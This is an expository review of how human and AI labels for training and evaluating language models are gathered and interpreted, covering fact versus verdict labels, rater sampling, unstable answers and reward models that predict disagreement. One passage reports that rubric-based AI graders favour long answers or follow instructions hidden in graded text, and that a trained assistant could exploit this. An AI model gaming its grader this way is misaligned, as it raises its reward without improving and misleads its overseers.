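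Computing verdicts from fact labels produced more violations in all four settings. The share of items on which the groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals. The difference was usually greater where the facts were debatable. The groups differed significantly on 63 per cent of the meals for which at least 20 per cent of the fact labels disagreed.

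Accumulated mistakes could explain part of this. If a person wrongly ticks each of three boxes 10 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, she will report a violation for 27 per cent of harmless items. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who judged violations were also less likely to report the feature itself. For example, people were less likely to describe the same dog as large when that would make it unsuitable for the building.

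Balagopalan and colleagues considered whether the labels differed only because people who saw the rule knew more about the situation. Someone might judge "high skin exposure" differently for an office than for a night out. So they gave another group the fact questions with context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's labels still differed significantly from the verdict labels in every setting, and for meals and pets the context made no significant difference to the fact labels. For comments, the context widened the gap, raising the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4 to 10 per cent. Asking for the features before the verdict had no significant effect, nor did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

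The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on fact labels and on verdict labels, then tested both against verdict labels. Those trained on fact labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Their average loss in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise to the training data, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of it. For comments, switching a small model from fact labels to verdict labels raised its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while keeping the fact labels and moving to a larger model raised it by 2.1 per cent.

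Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. Raters may want stronger evidence to report a dress code violation than to call a skirt short, because a wrong report could get someone into trouble. The researchers' experiments did not test this interpretation directly.

The experiments also did not establish that verdict labels are the right ones. They measured accuracy against those labels because the models were supposed to reproduce human judgments of violations. Balagopalan and colleagues say it is an open question whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict. A school that wanted its meal policy enforced to the letter might prefer the fact labels.

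Balagopalan and colleagues call fact labels "descriptive" and verdict labels "normative", which is confusing because Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" differently. Balagopalan and colleagues remark that both of Röttger's paradigms are descriptive in their sense, since raters in Röttger's experiment judged whether a post was hateful or met the criteria for hate speech, not whether the poster had broken a rule. This is true of the experiment, but a developer who has chosen the prescriptive paradigm can ask for either kind of label, so she has to decide separately whether her raters should report facts or give verdicts.

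A developer who replaces a general question with a checklist may therefore make her standard stricter even if the policy stays the same. Raters who would have passed the birthday speech might still tick "names a private individual" and "makes jokes at his expense". She could check for this by collecting verdict labels for a sample of items and comparing them with the checklist's verdicts. If the checklist is too strict, she can change how she combines its answers into a verdict.

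The same problem could affect the guideline-centred method, because it too computes the class from raters' answers. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the classes so that raters can't choose a class first and then find a guideline to justify it. Balagopalan's results suggest that hiding the consequences can change the answers. The effect may be small when raters sort news sentences, since calling a sentence subjective gets nobody into trouble. For labels about misconduct, a developer would need to test for the effect.

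### From human raters to AI graders

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model apply the standard. Anthropic introduced an influential early version, constitutional AI, in 2022. As He and colleagues describe it, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and starts with a model that follows instructions even when they are harmful. A copy of the model criticises the original's responses to harmful instructions using a randomly chosen principle, and the original then revises them. After several rounds, the developer trains a new model on the revisions.

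The new model then writes pairs of responses, and an AI grader picks the response in each pair that better fits another randomly chosen principle. These choices serve as preference labels for reinforcement learning. People still decide what the constitution contains but no longer read each pair.

In the rubric-based rewards of 2025 and 2026, the standard is usually more specific. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight. For the birthday speech, the criteria might be to mention the brother's age (1 point), include a joke about his cooking (2 points) and leave out his divorce (3 points). A speech that mentions his age and leaves out the divorce but has no joke about his cooking would score 4 out of 6. An AI grader checks each criterion, and the total, a verdict computed from fact labels, becomes the reward used in training. Balagopalan and colleagues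 studied human raters, so it is uncertain whether AI graders also judge more strictly when asked about facts than when asked about violations.

Specific criteria seem to help. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the particular task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. *BenGER* (2026), a study of written answers to German legal problems, reports that AI graders agreed with people most on criteria with a clear structure and least on presentation and form. Its main AI grader was on average only 0.01 points from the human reviewers' mean score, so an accurate average can hide weak agreement on particular criteria.

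*SoK* describes a test in which attorneys had ranked answers written at three levels of quality. Comparing the answers in pairs recovered that ranking better than scoring them against rubrics. The review also finds that no rubric-based AI grader is yet robust to manipulation. Some favour long answers or follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. An assistant trained with such a grader could learn to exploit these weaknesses, because doing so raises its reward whether or not its responses improve.

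Graders still have to interpret a rubric. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a grader scoring a text for whether it covers "legitimate viewpoints" has to settle on one meaning of "legitimate", although political traditions disagree about it. A human rater might ask the developer what she meant, but an AI grader that can only return a score will do so without asking, and the developer may never learn that the score depended on a choice between meanings.

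### How consistently AI graders read the rules

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI graders agree when applying a long written standard. They gave the complete OpenAI model spec to three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each judge whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude flagged 48 per cent of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, and the other two each flagged about 36 per cent. Pairs of graders agreed 68 to 77 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

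The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the spec rather than carelessness. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. o3 judged that the response complied because everything in it was true. Claude judged that it broke the requirement for factual accuracy because it left out well-established science. The spec was unclear on whether an accurate but deliberately incomplete answer counts as factual. In another case, the assistant gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 flagged it as financial advice without a disclaimer.

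These graders would probably agree more often on everyday requests, because Zhang and colleagues generated their scenarios to force a choice between competing values. A study by He and colleagues used real chatbot conversations instead. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into separate rules and had five open models judge whether responses complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one grader dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85 per cent of conversations.

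Unanimity among five graders is a demanding test. If each independently reached the more common verdict 87 per cent of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the cases. He and colleagues also changed the form of the principles. Under Anthropic's wording, the grader chose which of two responses did more to support freedom and equality, whereas the adapted rule required every response to support them. An answer to a coding question may have nothing to do with freedom or equality, so the grader must decide whether irrelevance is a violation. Some of the disagreement may come from this change. But Constitutional AI has a related weakness, because it draws principles at random without checking that they apply.

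Graders agreed more when He and colleagues told them how to interpret a rule. The researchers borrowed 12 strategies from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and tested them on the five rules with the most disagreement. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the graders received no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. The developer still has to choose a strategy, because narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts, and graders can agree perfectly on a verdict the developer didn't intend.

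Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreements between AI graders to find the parts of a standard that need clearer definitions or more examples. This will catch many gaps, but not those that all the graders fill in the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 AI graders the same Thai bar exam answers, regulation and model answers that the three human examiners had used. On the missing citation, which the regulation didn't cover, 22 of the 26 gave scores in or near the range favoured by the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for three leading AI graders and 0.36 for the human examiners. A developer who consulted only the AI graders would have had little reason to suspect a gap in the regulation.

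## Collecting raters' own judgments: what the answers measure

Asking raters for their own judgments amounts to running a survey, so what the labels measure depends on whom the developer samples, how many people answer and how she words the question.

### The population, the sample and the number of raters

Before the developer can report that 60 per cent of people prefer the sarcastic note to the neighbour who drums at midnight over the other note, she has to decide whether she means her assistant's users or all adults in some country. Her raters are probably crowdworkers, who aren't a random sample of either group. If 75 per cent of crowdworkers prefer the sarcastic note but only 60 per cent of users do, hiring ten thousand crowdworkers will give her a very precise estimate that is about 15 percentage points too high for her users.

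Suppose she manages to draw users at random. The typical error in her estimate, called the standard error, is then

standard error = sqrt(p(1 - p) / n)

where p is the share of users who prefer the sarcastic note and n is the number of raters. For a 60/40 split:

- with 5 raters, sqrt(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points
- with 100 raters, sqrt(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

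Pollsters usually allow for two standard errors either side of an estimate. With five raters, that range runs from 16 per cent to above 100, so the sample rules out very little. Halving the standard error takes four times as many raters.

Many datasets have three to five raters per item, which is too few to show whether an item is controversial. When the rater population is split 60/40 on an item, three raters all agree 28 per cent of the time, and when it is split 90/10, they disagree 27 per cent of the time. With five raters, unanimity on the 60/40 item falls to 9 per cent, but disagreement on the 90/10 item rises to 41 per cent.

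Small panels are more useful for averages over many items. With three raters on each of 1,000 pairs of responses, the developer can estimate how often two users disagree, though not which pairs they disagree about. This works only if the raters change from pair to pair. If the same five people label all 1,000 pairs, her sample is only five people, and their tastes affect every figure she calculates. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) instead used a large panel on fewer items, with the same 100 people rating the harmfulness of 150 prompts, for a total of 15,000 ratings.

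### Three questions that sound alike

The developer could ask which note the rater prefers, which note most people would prefer, or which note the assistant should write. A rater might prefer the sarcastic note and expect most people to prefer it too, but still think the assistant should write the polite one because the user will still live below the drummer.

Only the question about raters' own preferences measures how tastes divide. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer the sarcastic note and every rater knows it. If raters are asked what most people would prefer, they will all choose the sarcastic note, and a 60/40 split will look like unanimity. Asking them to estimate the percentage who prefer it avoids this. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analysed toxicity data in which one group of people answered "Do you find this comment toxic?" and another estimated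 what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find it toxic.

People's estimates were systematically too low. Averaging more guesses helped at first, but the improvement soon levelled off because the guessers shared some of their errors. People also did worse when guessing the views of a group they didn't belong to, especially when women guessed what men would say.

Raters who are asked what the assistant should write give their view of a policy. If 40 per cent of them say that it should write the polite note, they are objecting to a rule under which it writes sarcastic ones, and some of them may like sarcasm themselves. A developer drafting a written standard can reasonably ask this question to learn what people would accept, but the answers are a poor guide to which note a particular user would enjoy.

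### PRISM: ratings tied to people

Most preference datasets contain little information about the people who made the choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good.

Participants first completed a survey about their background and values, in which they imagined instructing an AI model how to behave and scored how important it was that models be factual, creative and so on. They then held up to six conversations with language models so that the researchers could collect their reactions to particular responses. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered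 the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. By the end of 2023 the researchers had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses.

The qualities that participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing responses in the conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject of the conversation, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. Even so, a developer can't assume that the qualities people say they want in an assistant predict which of its answers they will like.

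The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models were hard to separate. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Because samples of 100 were noisy, some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. Panels drawn from one group, such as men, tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the American sample, panels of 100 white participants made slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse choices for non-white participants.

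No model was everyone's first choice. The most popular one among the Americans had a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick. Participants who preferred another model's answer didn't necessarily dislike this one's, since they may have rated the other only slightly higher.

PRISM's British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. But all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and as a whole they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They also wrote their own prompts, so few people rated the same response. PRISM is therefore better for studying how people differ than for measuring how opinion divides on a particular response.

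### Whether raters have a preference to report

A survey with the right sample and a clear question can still fail because the respondents have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier and later answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no settled view and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

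Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contains many non-attitudes, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What happened | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion but had to answer | Repeat the item later and see whether the answer changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
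| Constructed preference | The rater formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The question or task failed, for example because the rater misread it | Look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater reported a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Check that answers are stable and fit her related answers | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

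Constructed preferences can carry some information. If a rater chooses one response in 75 per cent of contexts, she has a weak preference for it. But her choice may also depend on things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order in which the responses appear. The answer format matters too, because people sometimes choose response A over response B and then give B the higher score. PRISM's slider ratings may therefore differ from the choices the same people would make between two responses.

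Raters may also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently over time, so repeating items won't reveal the problem. To find it, a developer would have to interview raters or test statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. A developer who mistakes different readings for different values may build a personalised model when a clearer question would have been enough.

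### The evidence for unstable answers

Ghafouri and colleagues first searched PRISM for repeats and found 44 cases in which a participant had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant had scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive.

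These proportions describe only answers that changed, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes largely because the exchanges were greetings. Some of the changes may instead have occurred because PRISM participants rated opening answers side by side, and a plain greeting might look good next to a worse one and mediocre next to a better one.

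The second test used PluriHarms, where no prompt appeared twice. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was judged more harmful, but in 7.9 per cent of paired scores the rater scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. A single researcher made these judgments, and raters may have noticed differences that he or she didn't.

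Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that raters were careless. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen out inconsistent people in advance.

Their most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters err in one direction, toward leniency. They gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency score and divided the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. If inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient, hiring more of them won't average out the error.

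The appendix supports a smaller effect. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of these two counts, 28 of 150 prompts. Removing the inconsistent raters would flip only the 17, or about 11 per cent. Some of those might have flipped with any random half of the raters, because a majority of five is unstable when raters are closely split on a prompt.

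### What a consistency filter removes

A more serious problem is that the inconsistency score measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, not whether she changes her mind. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation they would expect from the same number of her scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much her scores varied, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

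Two raters might score six prompts about self-harm, three asking how to support a friend and three asking for methods. The first rater scores all six at 90. The second gives 20 to the prompts about a friend and 95 to the requests for methods. Both would give the same scores next week, but the second rater has made a distinction that the first missed. The first rater counts as perfectly consistent because her scores don't vary within the theme. If the second rater uses high and low scores about equally often elsewhere, her ratio is close to 1, and she looks as if she has no real opinion.

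Her average is also lower, at 57.5 compared with 90. The way the score works could therefore explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency. This risk is especially high in PluriHarms because its creators deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to extremely harmful. To test the finding that consistent raters are stricter, researchers would need to have people rate the same prompts twice.

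Even filtering raters with a proper retest would remove people whose views are real but unsettled. Suppose 30 per cent of users always prefer the polite note to the drummer, 20 per cent always prefer the sarcastic one, and the other half waver, choosing the sarcastic note 70 per cent of the time. On any given day, 55 per cent of users will choose the sarcastic note. If the developer removes everyone who wavers, the majority reverses, and 60 per cent of those left prefer the polite note. The half who were removed will still be using the assistant.

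Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid answers and that nobody yet knows whether it improves reward models. They suggest milder measures, such as giving inconsistent answers less weight and letting raters say they are unsure. An "unsure" option seems especially useful for descriptive labels, because the developer can then report undecided people as a group instead of guessing who they are.

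Retesting is also cheap. They recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would spend another $250. The developer then learns how much of the disagreement in her data comes from raters changing their own answers.

### Language models as estimators of opinion

Large samples of people are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to estimate what a population thinks. Because a model is not a member of that population, its output answers the second of the three questions, what other people would say, and can be checked against those people's actual answers.

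Amin and colleagues compare models with people in these terms. They break down the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as follows:

squared error = bias² + cV + (1 - c)V / k

Here V is the variance of individual estimates around their average, and c is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. When randomly chosen people report their own views, the bias and c are both zero and V is p(1 - p), so the formula reduces to the squared standard error of a survey. A model's estimates have some bias but vary little, so one estimate can be more accurate than one person's label.

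In the toxicity data, at least 50 members of each target group had labelled each of 120 comments. One estimate from a GPT model predicted women's judgments about as accurately as the average of three to five women's own labels. That is useful to a developer who can afford only three raters, but an average of so few labels is imprecise, with a typical error of 22 to 28 points on a comment that splits women 60/40.

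The advantage depends on the group. In tests on DICES, a set of conversations with over 100 safety ratings each, the model's error rose as the target group became more specific and was generally larger for smaller racial groups. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to politics, aesthetics or cultural values without separate checks, and many preference labels concern these subjects.

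Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. The reasoning traces suggest that the models shifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic, a descriptive question, to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity, a prescriptive one. A human rater might make the same shift.

Models look less reliable when they are used to estimate a group's average rating over a collection of texts. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate how offensive statements would be as Reddit comments, and compared its averages with those of people in three age groups. They calculated confidence intervals that should have contained the human average at least 90 per cent of the time. With no examples in the prompt, the model's intervals did so 11.7 per cent of the time. Telling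 the model to answer as a person of a given background raised the figure only to 13.3 per cent, and showing it a few labelled examples raised the figure to 53.3 per cent. The model did much better on politeness, although its estimates for people over 50 were still unreliable.

These results are compatible with those of Amin and colleagues. On a single comment, three human labels contain so much random error that a slightly biased model can match them. Across a thousand comments the random error mostly cancels out, but the model's bias remains.

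A small human sample can correct that bias. Suppose a model gives 1,000 statements an average offensiveness of 2.4 out of 5, and people rate a random 100 of them. If the model scored those 100 statements 0.6 points higher on average than the people did, the developer subtracts 0.6 and reports 1.8. With such corrections, Mehrotra and colleagues got intervals for offensiveness that contained the human average 95 per cent of the time. They also tried collecting more of the human labels from groups the model seemed to misjudge. This reduced the average error for people over 50 from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised the error averaged over all three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0.

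Other researchers use models to simulate individual respondents, a practice called silicon sampling. Its accuracy can also depend on the group being simulated. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of public opinion in Singapore, cites earlier work there in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

Simulated respondents can also match the overall split of answers to each question without resembling real people. A model could reproduce the 60/40 split over the drummer's note and a similar split over rude birthday speeches, but miss the fact that the same people like both. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested for this kind of failure on two surveys. No model covered the range of real respondents as well as a human sample did. In the main tests, all of them did worse than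 a simple baseline that drew the answer to each question independently of the others. A developer who wants to serve people with different tastes needs to know which preferences occur together, so she still needs data like PRISM's, in which the same person answers many questions.

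## Telling error from difference of opinion

Five raters compare two notes to a neighbour who drums at midnight. Three choose the polite note and two choose the sarcastic one. Label noise is the gap between labels and their target, so nobody can say how much noise this vote contains until the developer decides whether the target is a written standard or the raters' own preferences.

### A three-two split under both readings

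Suppose the developer asked the raters to apply her written standard, and each of them does so correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The standard favours one of the notes, so at least two of the five labels are wrong. Across many items, a majority of five such raters is right about 94 per cent of the time. But that average includes all the items on which the raters agree or nearly agree, and a vote as close as this one is much weaker evidence. If the two notes were equally likely to be correct beforehand, then

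odds that the majority is right = (0.8 / 0.2)^(3 - 2) = 4 to 1

which is a probability of 80 per cent. The two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's, leaving the developer with the evidence of a single rater. A four-one vote would have given odds of 64 to 1. Raters this accurate would split three-two on about a quarter of items, so she can reasonably respond by collecting more labels or asking someone who knows the standard well.

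Now suppose she asked which note the raters liked better, and her users divide 60/40 in favour of the polite one. All five labels may be correct. A majority vote of five randomly chosen users picks the polite note about 68 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 users picks it about 98 per cent of the time. Whichever note wins, the final label leaves out the users who preferred the other. The noise comes from the developer replacing the labels with a single verdict, not from the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on human feedback, similarly argues that where several answers are valid, the way a developer combines labels determines which interpretations the model is exposed to in training.

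Votes alone can't show whether raters made errors or held different opinions. Raters who are correct 80 per cent of the time produce the same pattern of votes as a population that divides 80/20 on every item.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe both readings with one equation:

label the rater believes correct = shared correct label + personal difference

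Developers treat differences of opinion between raters as error in the prescriptive paradigm, but as part of what they want to measure in the descriptive one. Under both paradigms, raters can also make errors because an item is hard to read, they have a habit such as missing sarcasm, or their attention lapses. For example, a rater might mean to choose a sarcastic note but click on a polite one.

### What raters disagree about in preference data

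*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined disagreement between raters in two datasets of responses to prompts that came mostly from real users. (This is not the team that stress-tested OpenAI's model spec.) The makers of both datasets had published only combined labels, but they gave the researchers each rater's individual answers.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters compared each pair and said whether one response was significantly better, one was slightly better, or the two were tied. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. The original public release had about 10,000 pairs because the researchers had left out those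 with high disagreement.

The researchers called a pair diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters had significant preferences in both directions on 11 and 15 per cent of pairs, respectively.

These shares don't establish that the raters had different tastes. If four raters each identified the better response correctly 90 per cent of the time, they would still fail to agree on 34 per cent of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories:

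| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
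| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or defective content in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the assistant introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Either could be what the user wanted.

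Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75 per cent of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements result from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses and did not ask the raters why they chose as they did. A rater who chose a 356-word answer over a 53-word one would have noticed the length, but may have chosen it for its advice, or without reading to the end. Some choices may also have been non-attitudes, which would look the same in this analysis.

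The samples were also small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. Even with 100 pairs, a frequency of 20 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The three researchers' agreement on the causes (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, so they sometimes differed over why raters had disagreed, although they had written the categories themselves.

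The table better supports the weaker claim that in most diverging pairs, a reasonable person would have some grounds for preferring either response. Even that makes it risky to treat the minority's labels as mistakes. The errors category is an exception, because a rater who overlooks a false statement has made a mistake by almost any standard. This category accounts for nearly a quarter of the HelpSteer2 sample.

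### How models score divided pairs

If users strongly disagree about which of two responses is better, a developer might want her reward model to score them about equally, or at least closer together than two responses that everyone ranks the same way. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset.

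One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better one, 0.86 when most raters called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging pairs. The gap rose to 1.34 on pairs where raters had significant preferences in both directions, although the developer would want a smaller gap on these most divisive pairs than on diverging pairs overall.

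The researchers report similar behaviour from Bradley-Terry models, including those they trained on every rater's label instead of the majority label. The training objective causes this behaviour, so keeping all the labels doesn't solve the problem by itself.

AI graders, which developers use to compare finished models, were no better at detecting disagreement among raters. On MultiPref, a grader picked a winner for 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8 per cent of the diverging pairs. For the most divisive pairs, the figure was 76.0 per cent. It did detect some ties, picking a winner for only 42.6 per cent of the pairs that most raters had called tied.

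The researchers then trained models that predict how much raters' scores will vary. One version predicts an average score and a standard deviation for each response, which it can use to calculate how a group of raters would judge a pair. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's scores for the two responses as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more as a significant preference.

Suppose the predicted average difference between two responses is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90 per cent of raters will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20 per cent will call a tie and 45 per cent will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would show a gap of zero in both cases.

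To compare the models, the researchers measured how well each could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more likely to be divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Ordinary reward models don't predict disagreement, so for these the researchers treated a small gap in scores as the sign of a divisive pair.

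| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of 1-to-5 scores | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here means how often the model scored the response a rater had chosen above the alternative. The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the best Bradley-Terry model on each dataset. On MultiPref it did so without any loss of accuracy, but on HelpSteer2 the model that detected disagreement best was about two percentage points less accurate.

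An AUROC of 0.65 is modest, so a developer who discarded every pair that such a model flagged would lose many on which her raters agreed. The model is more useful for choosing what people should check, which is how Zhang and colleagues used it. They ranked the prompts in WildBench, a public test of chat models, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI grader always preferred the models that complied. Another eight prompts were underspecified. For six of those, at least one model asked the user to clarify, and in five of the six the grader preferred another response.

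A developer may have good reasons to make her assistant refuse or ask questions in such cases, and the benchmark would penalise her for it. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. They didn't report how many similar cases were among the lower-ranked prompts, so the exercise can't show how much better their method is than reading prompts at random.

### Asking raters to judge the reasons

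A developer could learn more about a disagreement by asking the raters for their reasons and later checking whether they still accept those reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about this task, although it sounds objective, and the researchers drew 500 items from a collection known for such disagreement.

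Four annotators with training in computational linguistics gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it to that item endorsed their own explanation.

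For one item, four annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One wrote that it did, but later joined the other three in rejecting that explanation. Two wrote that the text gave only the lowest price, so the question was open, and all four accepted this. The fourth wrote that the statements were contradictory because the text mentioned cents rather than dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the others accepted it.

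The contradiction label was therefore an error by the researchers' definition, although half the group thought the reasoning made sense. If the developer had let the other annotators decide, the label would have stayed.

Of the 878 different labels the annotators gave to the 500 items, 129 (about 15 per cent) were errors. The paper also reports self-identified errors on 188 items, or 37.6 per cent. That figure presumably counts every item with an explanation its own writer rejected, because 129 erroneous labels can't be spread over 188 items. Removing labels their writers no longer supported raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels whose explanations most other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69.

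Some of this rise comes from the method itself, since filtering out labels that other people reject necessarily leaves labels on which people agree. The rise to 0.50 is more informative because the annotators were withdrawing their own labels, but an annotator may have done this either because she noticed a slip or because someone else's argument changed her mind.

Real differences remained after either filter. Items averaged 1.76 different labels at the start, 1.50 after annotators had judged their own explanations, and 1.28 after they had judged one another's.

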